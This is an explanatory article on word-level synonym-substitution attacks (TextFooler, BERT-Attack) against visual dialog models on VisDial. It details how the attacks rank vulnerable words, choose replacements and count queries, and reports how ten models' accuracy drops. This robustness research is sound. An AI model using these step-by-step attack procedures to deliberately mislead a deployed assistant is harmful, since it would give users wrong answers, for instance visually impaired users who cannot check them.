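# Synonym-substitution attacks on visual dialog models

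## Visual dialog and what counts as an attack on it

In visual dialog, a model answers a series of questions about one image, and a question may depend on earlier questions and answers. A synonym-substitution attack automatically searches for a word replacement that keeps the meaning of the text but changes the model's answer. Researchers use these attacks to measure adversarial robustness, which is how well a model performs on the worst-case input that is still close to an ordinary one.

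Yu and Rieser (2023) believe that their paper, *Adversarial Textual Robustness of Visual Dialog*, was the first to try synonym-substitution attacks on visual dialog. Their opening example uses a picture of a street seen through a window. Earlier questions in the dialog ask whether the picture is in color and what room it shows. The next question is "Are any of them stores?", and the model's top answer is "Yes", which matches the human answer. When "retailers" replaces "stores", the top answer changes to "No", even though the image and the earlier dialog are the same.

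### The task and its dataset

Das, Kottur and colleagues (2016), in *Visual Dialog*, defined the task and built VisDial, the standard dataset for it. At round $t$ the model receives an image $I$, a question $Q_t$ and the dialog history $H$, which consists of the image caption $C$ and all earlier question-answer pairs:

$$H = (C, (Q_1, A_1), \dots, (Q_{t-1}, A_{t-1}))$$

The model also receives 100 candidate answers, which it has to rank from best to worst. One of them is the reference answer, which a person gave in the original conversation. Some models can only rank the candidates. Others can also write their own answer word by word, and they rank the candidates by how probable they find each one.

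The history always contains the human answers, even where the model would have answered differently, so a wrong answer in round three does not affect round four. Scoring an attack this way measures the damage to single answers but gives little information about how errors would carry through a whole conversation.

Das and colleagues collected the dialogs by pairing workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid online tasks. The questioner saw only a one-line caption and asked questions to imagine the hidden scene. The answerer saw both the caption and the image and replied in free text. The pair could stop after ten rounds. The first large release, version 0.9, covered about 123,000 photographs from COCO, a collection of everyday scenes.

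Yu and Rieser worked with version 1.0. It has 123,287 training dialogs, 2,064 validation dialogs and 8,000 test dialogs, according to *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* (2020). The training set is version 0.9, while the validation and test dialogs are about newly added photographs from Flickr (*Recursive Visual Attention in Visual Dialog*, 2018). Only participants in the VisDial challenge have access to the test set, so Yu and Rieser attacked the validation questions.

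In visual question answering (VQA), the older and better-known task, a model answers one free-standing question about an image. The people who wrote VQA questions could see the image, which biased the data. Das and colleagues found that a model can get 87% of the VQA questions beginning "Do you see a..." right by always answering "yes", without using the image. VisDial questioners could not see the image, which weakens that bias. VisDial is also more conversational. About 38% of its questions contain a pronoun, compared with 9% in VQA, and its answers average 2.9 words, compared with 1.1. The question about stores is typical, since it is impossible to tell what "them" refers to without the earlier rounds.

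VisDial questions are short, so an attacker has few words to change. Yu and Rieser give an average of 6.2 words, but Das and colleagues reported 5.1 for VisDial version 0.9 and 6.2 for VQA. Yu and Rieser's figure may include punctuation or may be a mistake. By either count, changing one word changes about a fifth or a sixth of the question.

An attacker who changes the question is changing the input that early visual dialog models relied on most. In the original experiments on version 0.9, a simple ranking model that received only the question put the reference answer first 41.2% of the time. When Das and colleagues also gave the same kind of model the image and the history, the figure rose only to 43.8%. A baseline that ranks answers by how common they are got 23.6%.

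### Scoring a ranked list

Das and colleagues used a program to assemble each list of 100 candidate answers. Each list contains the reference answer, the answers to the 50 most similar questions in the dataset, the 30 most popular answers overall, and random answers to fill the remaining places. The popular answers include both "grey" and "gray", and both "yes" and "yes it is". A model can therefore rank a good answer first that isn't the reference answer.

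Two of the usual scores, R@k and MRR, do not account for this problem. R@k is the share of questions for which the reference answer is among the model's top k candidates, so R@1 is ordinary accuracy. MRR, the mean reciprocal rank, is the average of 1 divided by the rank of the reference answer, so first place earns 1, second place 0.5, and tenth place 0.1.

NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) is the remedy, and the VisDial challenge has used it as its main score since 2018. Das, Parikh and Batra (2019), in *Response to “Visual Dialogue without Vision or Dialogue”*, describe how it works. Four people judged whether each candidate was a correct answer, and the relevance $r$ of a candidate is the fraction who said yes. The score adds up the relevance of the top $K$ candidates, with a discount for lower places, and divides by the best total that any ordering could reach:

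$$\mathrm{DCG}_K = \sum_{i=1}^{K} \frac{r_i}{\log_2(i+1)}, \qquad \mathrm{NDCG} = \frac{\mathrm{DCG}_K}{\mathrm{DCG}_K \text{ of the ideal ordering}}$$

The cut-off $K$ differs from question to question. It is the number of candidates that at least one annotator marked as correct.

The street scene can serve as a worked example if one cuts the list down to four candidates and lets the attack swap the first two. (In the figure that Yu and Rieser print, some of the lower candidates change as well.)

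| Rank | Before the attack | Relevance | After the attack | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 0.8 | No | 0 |
| 2 | No | 0 | Yes | 0.8 |
| 3 | I think so | 0.2 | I think so | 0.2 |
| 4 | I can not tell | 0.2 | I can not tell | 0.2 |

The reference answer "Yes" falls from first place to second. R@1 for this question goes from 1 to 0 and the reciprocal rank from 1 to 0.5, while R@5 would not move at all. For NDCG, three candidates have a relevance above zero, so $K = 3$ and the fourth row drops out. The ideal ordering puts 0.8 first and the two 0.2s after it:

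$$0.8 + \frac{0.2}{\log_2 3} + \frac{0.2}{\log_2 4} \approx 1.026$$

Before the attack, the model's ordering has a DCG of $0.8 + 0 + 0.1 = 0.9$, which gives an NDCG of about 0.88. After the attack, the DCG is $0 + 0.505 + 0.1 = 0.605$ and the NDCG is about 0.59. The cut-off lowers both NDCG values, which would be 0.96 and 0.67 if the sum included all four rows.

Suppose the candidate in second place had been "Yep", also with a relevance of 0.8. The same swap would lower R@1 and MRR by the same amount but leave NDCG unchanged. Yu and Rieser report all three metrics because R@1 alone would count a move from "yes" to "yep" as a full success for the attacker.

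NDCG also has limitations. It needs human relevance ratings, which only about 2,000 VisDial items have, according to Yu and Rieser. The validation dialogs contain about 20,000 questions. Raising NDCG can also lower other scores. Nguyen (2022), in *Machine Intelligence that Understands Visual and Linguistic Information and Interacts with Humans and Environments*, trained a group of visual dialog models further on the relevance ratings. Their combined NDCG on the test set rose from 66.5 to 74.9, but their MRR fell from 63.2 to 52.1. A model with a high NDCG may therefore be rather poor at finding the answer the person in the dialog gave, and a fall in one score after an attack is hard to interpret without the others.

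### The attack condition

Write $F$ for the model's top answer, $X$ for the sentence under attack and $Y$ for the reference answer. The sentence can be the current question or a piece of the history. The attack starts from a case where the model is right, $F(X) = Y$, and looks for an altered sentence $X_{adv}$ such that

$$F(X_{adv}) \neq Y$$

An attack cannot count as successful on a question the model already gets wrong. The best model in the original VisDial paper ranked the reference answer first on 45.6% of questions, so an attacker would have fewer than half of them to work on.

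Taken alone, the condition is also far too easy to meet, because any unrelated question will do. Yu and Rieser add three requirements, which they credit to work on text attacks by Morris and colleagues from 2020:

- **Similar meaning.** The similarity between old and new sentence must reach a threshold, $\mathrm{Sim}(X, X_{adv}) \geq \varepsilon$. To compute it, Yu and Rieser turn both sentences into vectors with the Universal Sentence Encoder, a neural network made for this purpose, and take the cosine of the angle between them.
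- **Grammaticality.** The new sentence must be fluent and grammatical.
- **Label consistency.** People must still judge the original answer correct after the change.

A valid attack must pass both the similarity test and the label-consistency test, because a substituted question can pass one and fail the other. "Is the lamp on?" and "Is the lamp off?" share nearly all their words, and a sentence encoder may well place them close together, but they have opposite answers. "Are any of them buildings?" would keep the answer "Yes" for the street scene, but it is plainly a different question from the one about stores.

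Only the cosine can be used inside an automatic search, though, because a program can compute it thousands of times. People have to look at the picture to judge whether "Yes" is still the right answer, and Yu and Rieser could ask them only after the search had produced its sentences. The search therefore uses the encoder in place of human judgment, and how well that works has to be tested.

Replacing "stores" with "retailers" seems fair by every criterion. The sentence is stiff but grammatical, and most people who see shops in the street would still answer yes. A pedant could object that a store is a place and a retailer is a business.

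### Who the attacker is

Yu and Rieser assume a black-box attack, in which the attacker sees only the model's predictions. They describe most earlier attacks on systems that combine images and text as white-box, meaning that the attacker could read the model's parameters, gradients and architecture. A white-box attacker could, for instance, directly target the attention mechanism, which determines how heavily the model weighs each image region and word. A black-box attacker has to query the model with altered questions and observe its predictions, and Yu and Rieser point out that a long run of queries raises the risk of discovery.

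Even so, this attacker knows more than the label suggests. An attack succeeds when the model stops giving the reference answer, so the attacker has to know that answer. Benchmark data includes the answers, but someone attacking a deployed system would have to look at each picture first to work out the answer.

Yu and Rieser do not alter the images. They acknowledge that changes to an image are easier to hide than changes to a sentence, but consider black-box attacks on the image very unlikely in practice. The models they tested use image features that an object detector computes in advance, so an attacker would have to run the detector again for every trial, which would take a lot of time and computation.

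The more persuasive reason to care about these failures is that they can happen without an attacker. Yu and Rieser (2022) point out in *Adversarial Robustness of Visual Dialog*, the preprint of the same study, that some adversarial inputs occur naturally. An unlucky choice of word can make a visual dialog model fail, much as fog can make a vision system fail. People do say "retailers" now and then, and a British user will write "colour" every time. The first application that Das and colleagues list for visual dialog is helping visually impaired people understand their surroundings, and those users often couldn't check a "No" against the scene.

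An attack's success rate is the share of questions for which the search can find a harmful rewording. We cannot infer from it how often ordinary users would get a wrong answer, because the search tries replacements until one works, whereas a speaker picks a single wording, usually a common one. How often people would choose a harmful wording would have to be measured on real users' questions.

### Words, characters and sentences

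Attacks on text can change characters, words or sentences. A character-level attack misspells something, as in "Are any of them stroes?", and Yu and Rieser note in the preprint that a spell checker can often catch it. A sentence-level attack rewrites a longer phrase or the whole question, perhaps as "Does the street have anywhere to shop?". This gives the attacker much more freedom but makes it hard to guarantee that the meaning stays the same. A word-level attack swaps one real word for another, so a spell checker finds nothing, and the two versions are easy to compare because only one word differs. Yu and Rieser chose this level and adapted two existing methods, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which other researchers had developed for text-only models.

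Researchers had tested visual question answering (VQA) models with adversarial wording some years earlier. Yu and Rieser name a 2018 paper by Haoyue Shi and colleagues as the closest to their own. As they describe it, Shi and colleagues attacked VQA with contrastive examples and did not try to preserve the original sentence's meaning. A model may be right to change its answer under such an attack, so the results concern a different weakness. Also in 2018, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin tested VQA and text-only models on rewordings meant to be semantically equivalent, which is much closer to swapping "stores" and "retailers". Both studies used single questions, so they could not show what happens when a model can also draw on a caption and several rounds of conversation.

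## How a synonym attack chooses a word and replaces it

TextFooler and BERT-Attack, the two methods that Yu and Rieser adapted, follow the same plan. They first find the words that matter most to the victim model, which is the model under attack, and then try replacements for those words until the model's top answer changes. The main difference is where the replacements come from. For a visual dialog question, the procedure runs roughly like this:

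1. Give the victim the original question. If its top answer isn't the reference answer, skip the question.
2. Delete one word, query the victim again, and record how far its prediction moves. Do this for every word.
3. Sort the words by that change, largest first, and drop stop words such as "is" and "the".
4. Take the first word on the list and propose replacements for it.
5. Discard replacements that fail automatic checks on part of speech and similarity of meaning.
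6. Query the victim with the remaining versions of the question.
7. Stop when the top answer differs from the reference answer. If no replacement achieves that, move on to the next word.

Chiang and Lee (2022) write in *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* that attacks on text classifiers usually follow much the same sequence.

### Scoring the words

Write $F_Y(X)$ for the probability that the victim gives to the reference answer $Y$ when the question is $X$, and $X_{\setminus w}$ for the question without the word $w$. Jin, Jin and colleagues (2019), in *Is BERT Really Robust?*, the paper that introduced TextFooler, define the importance of a word as the probability lost by deleting it:

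$$I_w = F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})$$

This applies as long as the reference answer stays on top. If deleting the word puts a different answer $\bar{Y}$ in first place, they add whatever that answer gained:

$$I_w = \big(F_Y(X) - F_Y(X_{\setminus w})\big) + \big(F_{\bar{Y}}(X_{\setminus w}) - F_{\bar{Y}}(X)\big)$$

A word therefore scores especially high if removing it changes the answer. The highest-scoring word is the vulnerable word.

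BERT-Attack (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2020) uses only the first formula and applies it to the victim's raw output score. It puts a mask symbol in the word's place instead of deleting the word, so the sentence keeps its length. TextFooler's published code also inserts a placeholder, although the paper describes a deletion. When a GitHub user pointed this out, the reply was that a test of both versions had shown a difference that was "not obvious". Yu and Rieser write that they delete the word, but they built on the published code of both methods, so their scores may come from placeholders too.

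With either version, the victim model receives a damaged question. "What color is the?" lacks the word "house", but it is also unlike anything a questioner would type, so part of the change in the prediction may come from the broken sentence rather than from the missing word. I expect this to matter more for a question of five or six words than for a film review of two hundred.

The scoring step also needs more information than a user normally gets. Jin and colleagues assume that the attacker receives the victim model's confidence scores along with its predictions. If a visual dialog system replied only "White", the attacker could not tell how much probability "White" had lost, and so could not compute either formula.

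### A worked example

One of the questions Yu and Rieser successfully attacked is "What color is the house?" Suppose the reference answer is "White" and the victim model gives it a probability of 0.50, followed by "Gray" at 0.30. All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Deleted word | Remaining question | Probability of "White" | Top answer | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| what | color is the house? | 0.45 | White | 0.05 |
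| color | What is the house? | 0.10 | Brick | 0.76 |
| is | What color the house? | 0.48 | White | 0.02 |
| the | What color is house? | 0.49 | White | 0.01 |
| house | What color is the? | 0.38 | White | 0.12 |

The first formula applies to four of the words. Deleting "color" makes "Brick" the top answer and raises its probability from 0.04 to 0.40, so the second formula gives $(0.50 - 0.10) + (0.40 - 0.04) = 0.76$. The words "what", "is" and "the" are on the stop-word list, which leaves "color" ranked first and "house" second.

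Suppose "colour" is the only replacement for "color" that passes the checks, and it raises the probability of "White" from 0.50 to 0.51. That doesn't help the attacker, so the search keeps "color" and moves on to "house".

| Replacement for "house" | Sentence similarity | Result of the checks | Probability of "White" | Top answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| home | 0.88 | passes | 0.34 | Gray (0.37) |
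| residence | 0.81 | passes | 0.29 | Gray (0.42) |
| housed | not computed | wrong part of speech | no query | no query |
| senate | 0.41 | too dissimilar | no query | no query |

Two replacements succeed, "home" and "residence", and the methods choose between them differently. TextFooler tests all the surviving candidates and keeps the successful one whose sentence is most similar to the original, which is "home". BERT-Attack stops at the first candidate that works, so it would return "residence" if that came before "home" in its list. Yu and Rieser describe a different rule, trying the most similar candidate first and continuing until one succeeds. In their printed examples, one of the two methods changed "house" to "home" and the other changed it to "residence".

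If neither candidate had changed the top answer, TextFooler and BERT-Attack would both have kept the one that lowered the probability of "White" the most and moved on to the next word. They would also have kept "colour" earlier if it had lowered that probability a little, and the final question would then have contained two altered words. On long texts, substitutions can accumulate this way until the classifier's output changes, but an attack on a short question can run out of words first.

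TextFooler would have made nine queries in this example: one for the original question, five for the deletions, one for "colour" and two for the replacements of "house".

### TextFooler and counter-fitted vectors

TextFooler finds replacements by comparing word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. Two words count as similar if the cosine between their vectors is high. For each word it attacks, TextFooler takes up to 50 of the nearest neighbors whose cosine with the original word is above 0.7. Jin and colleagues chose both values by trial. A longer list or a lower cut-off would give the attacker more words to try but would allow larger changes in meaning.

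Ordinary word vectors would be a poor source of synonyms. Training places words close together if they occur in similar contexts, as opposites do. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) found that the nearest neighbors of "east" in GloVe, a widely used set of vectors, were "west", "north" and "south". The neighbors of "expensive" included both "pricey" and "inexpensive". An attack that used these vectors would often reverse the meaning of the question, so the victim model should change its answer.

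Mrkšić and colleagues correct existing vectors with lists of known synonyms and antonyms. They define the distance between two words as $d = 1 - \cos$ and then adjust the vectors to make the following cost as small as possible, where $d$ is the distance before the adjustment and $d'$ the distance after it:

$$\sum_{(u,w) \in A} \max(0,\, 1 - d'_{uw}) \;+\; \sum_{(u,w) \in S} d'_{uw} \;+\; \sum_{i} \sum_{j \in N(i)} \max(0,\, d'_{ij} - d_{ij})$$

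The first sum runs over the antonym pairs $A$ and pushes them apart. If "expensive" and "inexpensive" start with a cosine of 0.8, their distance is 0.2 and the pair adds 0.8 to the sum. The pair adds nothing when the two vectors are at right angles. The second sum pulls the synonym pairs $S$ together until they point in the same direction. The third sum adds a penalty whenever a word moves away from one of its original close neighbors $N(i)$, to preserve what the vectors already captured about words on neither list.

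The lists contained 12,802 antonym pairs and 31,828 synonym pairs, taken from two lexical databases, for a vocabulary of about 76,000 words. The adjustment took less than two minutes on a laptop. Mrkšić and colleagues tested the adjusted vectors on SimLex-999, a set of word pairs that people ranked by similarity of meaning. The rank correlation with the human ranking rose from 0.41 to 0.58 for the GloVe vectors, and from 0.69 to 0.74 for a second set of vectors already specialized for similarity. The average correlation between an individual annotator's ranking and the overall human ranking was 0.78.

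After counter-fitting, the nearest neighbors of "expensive" are "costly", "pricy", "overpriced", "pricey" and "afford". The opposites are gone, but "afford" is a verb and cannot replace "expensive". The neighbors of "British" are "Brits", "London", "BBC", "UK" and "Britain", which are related words but not synonyms. TextFooler still depends on its later checks to remove unsuitable candidates.

### BERT-Attack and the mask

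BERT-Attack gets its replacements from BERT, a masked language model, which is a neural network trained to fill in hidden words from the words around them. Unlike a word's neighbors in a vector space, which are the same in every sentence, BERT's predictions depend on the sentence it receives. Li and colleagues hoped this would make the replacements more fluent.

According to Li and colleagues' own paper, BERT-Attack leaves the word to be replaced in the sentence and takes BERT's most probable predictions for its position. OpenAttack, a code library that re-implements the method, also passes the complete sentence through BERT. Chiang and Lee contradict this by classing BERT-Attack as "mask-infilling", in which the attacker hides the word and takes the model's best guesses for the gap. The confusion may come from the scoring step, where BERT-Attack does use a mask symbol, but to hide the word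 from the victim model.

Li and colleagues explain why they leave the target word unmasked with the sentence "I like the cat." If the attacker masks "cat", then "dog" fits the gap just as well. The difference is even more important in visual dialog. If "house" is masked in "What color is the house?", then "car", "shirt" or "dog" would each make a fluent question, but about a different object with a different right answer. If "house" stays in the sentence, BERT is likely to predict "house" or something close to it. The attacker removes the original word from BERT's predictions and works through the rest. Chiang and Lee's audit of candidate words examined masked and unmasked input separately, so their results for unmasked input apply to BERT-Attack.

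Leaving the word in place also takes less computation. One pass through BERT produces candidates for every position in the sentence, whereas masking would need a new pass for each word.

BERT splits rare words into pieces, which makes them harder to replace. If a word has $t$ pieces and each has $K$ candidates, there are $K^t$ combinations, and most of them aren't words. Li and colleagues use BERT to rank the combinations by plausibility and keep the best ones. OpenAttack uses only four candidates per piece and at most 24 combinations, so for a three-piece word it considers 24 of the 64 possibilities.

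BERT can also suggest opposites, since "on" and "off" fit many of the same sentences. Li and colleagues used a dictionary to remove antonyms when they attacked sentiment classifiers, though they acknowledge that the candidates can be antonyms or unrelated words. Yu and Rieser also filter out antonyms.

### Words with several meanings

Each spelling has a single vector in TextFooler's space, so all the meanings of a word share the same neighbors. In one of Yu and Rieser's examples, TextFooler turned "Is it a flat screen?" into "Is it a loft screen?", presumably because a flat can also be an apartment. In another, it turned "Is it a close up of their faces or their bodies?" into "Is it a close up of their confront or their bodies?", because to face something is to confront it. A part-of-speech check should have rejected both replacements, but the automatic tagger missed them. "Flat" is an adjective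 here and "loft" is a noun, while "faces" is a noun and "confront" is a verb.

Jin and colleagues had already reported the same weakness in text-only data. One of their attacks replaced "shows" with "testify" in "One man shows the ransom money to the other." The two words can have similar meanings in a courtroom, but not in this sentence. Another attack replaced "biking" with "motorcycle".

A person who read "loft screen" would probably notice a mistake and might not know how to answer. If the victim model changes its answer to such a question, the change is weak evidence of how well it handles synonyms.

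Yu and Rieser conclude that BERT-Attack can use the context to tell the meanings apart. I think this is plausible given how the method works, but their examples are weak evidence for it. For the question about bodies, BERT-Attack replaced "faces" with "face". That avoids the absurd verb, but it is only the singular of the same word and makes the sentence slightly ungrammatical. For the flat screen, they list no BERT-Attack result, so although the method avoided "loft", they don't show it finding a good synonym for "flat". A proper test would count wrong-sense replacements for both methods over a large sample.

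Context also helps only when there is enough of it. Li and colleagues expected their method to produce less sensible replacements for extremely short texts, and suggested combining it with ordinary synonym lists in those cases. BERT proposes words from the question alone, and "Is it flat?" doesn't show whether the conversation is about a television or a field. The image and the earlier rounds would often make this clear, but only the victim model receives them.

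### What short questions change

Jin and colleagues tested TextFooler on film reviews averaging 215 words and news articles averaging 885. Yu and Rieser's questions average 6.2 words by their count, and many of those words are stop words. Removing the stop words from "Is it sunny?" leaves only "sunny" to attack, and removing them from "How many?" leaves only "many". With one word left, the scores cannot affect the order of attack.

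The attacks altered about 17% of the words in each question, with little variation between the ten victim models or the two methods. Yu and Rieser interpret this as about one altered word per question, since one word in six is 16.7%. Some questions could have two changes, but there can't be many, because short questions raise the average even with one change, which is a third of the words in a three-word question.

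OpenAttack's version of BERT-Attack has a limit that would produce a similar result. It stops replacing words once the number of changed words exceeds a fifth of the words in the question, rounded down. This allows at most two changes in a question of five to nine words, and only one in a shorter question. Yu and Rieser do not report which limit they used.

The same code's scoring loop stops one item before the end of the sentence, so the attack never replaces the last item. This does no harm if the question mark counts as a separate item. Otherwise, the attack can't replace "house" in "What color is the house?" or "sunny" in "Is it sunny?". Yu and Rieser's attack did replace "house", so either their code treats the question mark separately or it differs from OpenAttack's.

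### Queries and strength

Yu and Rieser report an average of 5.2 queries per question for BERT-Attack and between 19.7 and 20.1 for TextFooler. The difference fits their stopping rules, since TextFooler tests every candidate that survives the filters before choosing one, while BERT-Attack stops at the first success. The gap was similar on text-only data. Li and colleagues report 16 queries for BERT-Attack and 60 for TextFooler on sentences of about eight words from SNLI, a dataset in which a model judges whether one sentence follows from another.

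However, 5.2 queries seems too low for the whole procedure. OpenAttack counts one query for every word it scores and one for every replacement it tries, so a six-word question would use six queries before the first replacement. Yu and Rieser also ran a version that picks the word at random, which needs no scoring queries, and it averaged 5.2 as well. Their figure therefore probably includes only the replacements. If so, adding one query per word would bring the totals to about 11 for BERT-Attack and 26 for TextFooler, and the ratio between them would fall from almost four to a little over two. BERT-Attack would still use fewer queries, but its advantage for an attacker worried about being noticed would be smaller than the published figures suggest.

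TextFooler hurt the top answer more than BERT-Attack did, causing a larger relative drop in R@1 for all ten models. The largest gap was between a 22.5% drop with TextFooler and an 18.0% drop with BERT-Attack. On MCA-I-H, which receives the image and the dialog history along with the question, TextFooler caused a 13.8% drop and BERT-Attack a 9.6% drop.

The order reverses for R@5, where BERT-Attack caused the larger drop for eight of the ten models. On MCA-I-H, R@5 fell by 14.6% under BERT-Attack and by 12.5% under TextFooler. So TextFooler more often moved the reference answer out of first place, but BERT-Attack more often moved it out of the top five. This may be because TextFooler prefers the most similar successful replacement, and a milder change might move the answer down only a place or two, but Yu and Rieser did not test this.

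TextFooler's advantage on R@1 would have been hard to predict from most earlier text-only results. Li and colleagues compared the two methods on four classification datasets, and BERT-Attack reduced the victim's accuracy further on every one. On IMDB film reviews, accuracy fell from 90.9% to 11.4% under BERT-Attack and to 13.6% under TextFooler. The exception was the set of eight-word SNLI sentences, where TextFooler brought accuracy down to 4.0% and BERT-Attack to 7.4%. VisDial questions are shorter still, so TextFooler's advantage on them is consistent with Li and colleagues' warning about very short texts. This isn't a strict rule, though, because BERT-Attack was slightly ahead on the eleven-word sentences of MNLI, a similar dataset.

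### Does it matter which word the attack chooses?

Yu and Rieser tested the scoring step by running BERT-Attack on MCA-I-H twice, once on the vulnerable word and once on a randomly chosen word. The model's R@1 fell from 50.0% to 45.2% with the vulnerable word and to 46.2% with the random word, relative drops of 9.6% and 7.6%. NDCG fell by 8.4% and 6.0%, respectively.

Choosing words at random thus did about four fifths as much damage as choosing them by score. Other researchers had made the same comparison on text-only tasks and found very different results. The last column below gives the damage from random choice as a share of the damage from scored choice.

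| Test | Average words | Before | After, scored choice | After, random choice | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler on news topics (Jin and colleagues) | 43 | 94.2 | 12.5 | 80.8 | 16% |
| TextFooler on film reviews (Jin and colleagues) | 20 | 86.0 | 11.5 | 68.3 | 24% |
| TextFooler on SNLI (Jin and colleagues) | 8 | 89.4 | 4.0 | 59.2 | 35% |
| BERT-Attack on MNLI (Li and colleagues) | 11 | 85.1 | 7.9 | 20.2 | 84% |
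| BERT-Attack on VisDial (Yu and Rieser) | 6.2 | 50.0 | 45.2 | 46.2 | 79% |

In the three TextFooler tests, the scores matter less as the text gets shorter, as expected, since a random choice among a few words often picks the right one. But length alone does not explain the MNLI result, where random choice did 84% of the damage although the sentences are longer than those in SNLI. When Li and colleagues started with the least important word, accuracy still fell from 85.1% to 27.2%.

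Jin and colleagues altered the same share of words in both conditions, so a random attack that changed unimportant words could not compensate by changing more. In Li and colleagues' test, the random attack did alter more words, 12.2% compared with 8.8%. If a search can continue until it succeeds, a bad starting order leads to extra changes but does not necessarily make the attack fail, so scoring mainly keeps the number of changes small.

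In Yu and Rieser's test, both versions altered about one word per question (17.0% and 16.7% of the words), so extra changes cannot explain why random choice did so well. The small number of eligible words is a better explanation. Imagine that every question has exactly two words left after the stop words, as "What color is the house?" does, and that the attack tries only one of them. A random choice then picks the vulnerable word half the time. If the vulnerable word produces a drop of 9.6% and the average is 7.6%, the other word must produce a drop of 5.6%:

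$$0.5 \times 9.6 + 0.5 \times 5.6 = 7.6$$

Real questions vary, so 5.6% is only a rough guide. Still, it suggests that scoring adds so little because the random attack often picks the vulnerable word by chance, and because the second-best word is also a fairly good target.

Even the remaining advantage is somewhat uncertain. The two versions differ by one percentage point of R@1, or about 21 questions on the base of 2,064 that Yu and Rieser use to count successful attacks. They give no results for repeated random draws, so we don't know how much the random version's score would vary between runs. Scored choice did better on all five measures they report, but these come from the same questions and rankings, so they are not independent confirmations.

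The small difference makes the attack somewhat more practical. Scoring is the step that needs the victim model's probabilities, so an attacker who sees only the top answer can't use it. On MCA-I-H, such an attacker could pick a content word at random, try replacements until the answer changed, and still cause most of the damage. Random choice would also avoid one query per word, which might be about half of BERT-Attack's total for a question of average length.

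## What attacks on the question do to models with and without dialog history

Changing a word in the question lowered the accuracy of all ten models that Yu and Rieser attacked, but some lost much more than others. Under BERT-Attack, R@1 fell by 18.0% for a model that received only the question and image, and by 9.6% for a closely related model that also received the dialog history. The comparison between these two models supports Yu and Rieser's conclusion that history makes visual dialog models more robust, but the results for the other eight are harder to interpret.

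### The ten victim models

All ten models receive the question, but they differ in what else they receive and in where they combine it.

In *History for Visual Dialog*, Agarwal, Bui and colleagues (2020) built the first five models from Modular Co-Attention (MCA), a design that had won the 2019 VQA challenge. MCA relies on attention, in which a network gives each item in a list a weight and works mainly with the heavily weighted ones. The network first weighs the words of the question against each other, then uses the question to weigh 36 regions of the image, the text of the history, or both.

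- MCA-I receives the question and the image. It treats every question as a separate VQA question.
- MCA-H receives the question and the history but no image.
- MCA-I-H has two parallel streams, one for the image and one for the history, and joins their results only at the end. This is late fusion.
- MCA-I-HGQ combines its inputs earlier. It uses the history to enrich the question, so that "they" in "What color are they?" can stand for the skiers in an earlier round, and then uses the enriched question to weigh the image regions.
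- MCA-I-VGH first connects the history to regions of the image and then picks out what is relevant to the question. According to Yu and Rieser, its encoder uses only a single round of history.

The sixth model, RvA (Recursive Visual Attention), goes back through the earlier rounds and adjusts its attention to the image until its confidence about what the question refers to is high enough. An ensemble of six RvA models won the 2019 VisDial challenge.

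P1 and P1+P2 come from *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (Qi, Niu and colleagues, 2019), which proposes two changes that fit almost any visual dialog model. P1 removes the dialog history from the final vector that the model uses to score answers. P2 treats the preferences of the people who wrote and rated the answers as a hidden influence on the data. In practice, P2 mostly means training the model further on human relevance ratings.

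The last two models, SLG and SLG+KT, use sparse graph learning. This 2021 method represents the rounds of a dialog as points in a graph and learns a small number of links between them. KT stands for knowledge transfer from a pre-trained model, which Yu and Rieser identify as P1/P2.

### R@1 before and after the attacks

The numbers in parentheses are relative drops, and the second column gives Yu and Rieser's own labels.

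| Model | Input besides the question | R@1 before | After BERT-Attack | After TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCA-I | image | 46.6 | 38.2 (18.0%) | 36.1 (22.5%) |
| MCA-H | history | 45.9 | 40.0 (12.9%) | 39.1 (14.8%) |
| MCA-I-HGQ | image, history | 50.8 | 45.6 (10.2%) | 44.2 (13.0%) |
| MCA-I-VGH | image, history | 48.6 | 43.3 (10.9%) | 41.5 (14.6%) |
| MCA-I-H | image, history | 50.0 | 45.2 (9.6%) | 43.1 (13.8%) |
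| RvA | image, history | 49.9 | 43.9 (12.0%) | 43.6 (12.6%) |
| P1 | image | 48.8 | 43.5 (10.9%) | 42.6 (12.7%) |
| P1+P2 | image, history | 41.9 | 37.1 (11.5%) | 35.8 (14.6%) |
| SLG | image, history | 49.1 | 43.9 (10.6%) | 43.1 (12.2%) |
| SLG+KT | image, history | 48.7 | 42.6 (12.5%) | 41.6 (14.6%) |

The five MCA models provide the best evidence that history protects against attacks, because they share the same building blocks. BERT-Attack lowers MCA-I's accuracy by 8.4 percentage points and MCA-H's by 5.9, while TextFooler lowers them by 10.5 and 6.8. Starting accuracy can't explain why MCA-I loses more, because the two models start at almost the same level, 46.6% for MCA-I and 45.9% for MCA-H.

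MCA-I-H, which is MCA-I with dialog history added, is 3.4 points more accurate than MCA-I on the original questions. After either attack, the gap roughly doubles to 7.0 points.

Yu and Rieser attribute the effect to redundancy. If a caption already mentions a red house, a model that can't interpret "What color is the residence?" may still get the answer from the caption. Das and colleagues had shown earlier that the history contains a lot of information about the scene. People who received the question and the history, but no image, ranked the reference answer in their top five 70.5% of the time. The best of the original VisDial models, which also received the image, did so 69.4% of the time.

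Yu and Rieser added the claim about redundancy in the published version of their paper, where they support it with a separate experiment that alters the history instead of the question. They did not mention redundancy in the abstract or conclusions of the preprint.

The ranking among the history models is much less clear. Yu and Rieser call MCA-I-H the least vulnerable model, but this is true only for R@1 under BERT-Attack. Their main results compare the models on four scores under two attacks. SLG has the smallest relative drop in five of these eight comparisons, MCA-H in two and MCA-I-H in one. They write that RvA is generally less robust than the MCA models, yet under TextFooler its R@1 drops by less than that of any MCA model. MCA-I, however, has the largest drop in all eight comparisons, tying with SLG+KT in one.

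Relative drops can also mislead when models start from different scores. Under BERT-Attack, P1+P2 has a larger relative drop than P1 (11.5% versus 10.9%), which Yu and Rieser read as a slight loss of robustness. But P1+P2 loses fewer percentage points (4.8 versus 5.3). Its relative drop is larger only because it started from a lower score, 41.9%.

### Does history matter for accuracy?

Yu and Rieser contrast their finding with earlier claims that dialog history hardly matters, but those claims were about accuracy on unaltered questions. Both findings could be true, because a model could gain little accuracy from history on those questions and still benefit from it when a question contains an unusual word.

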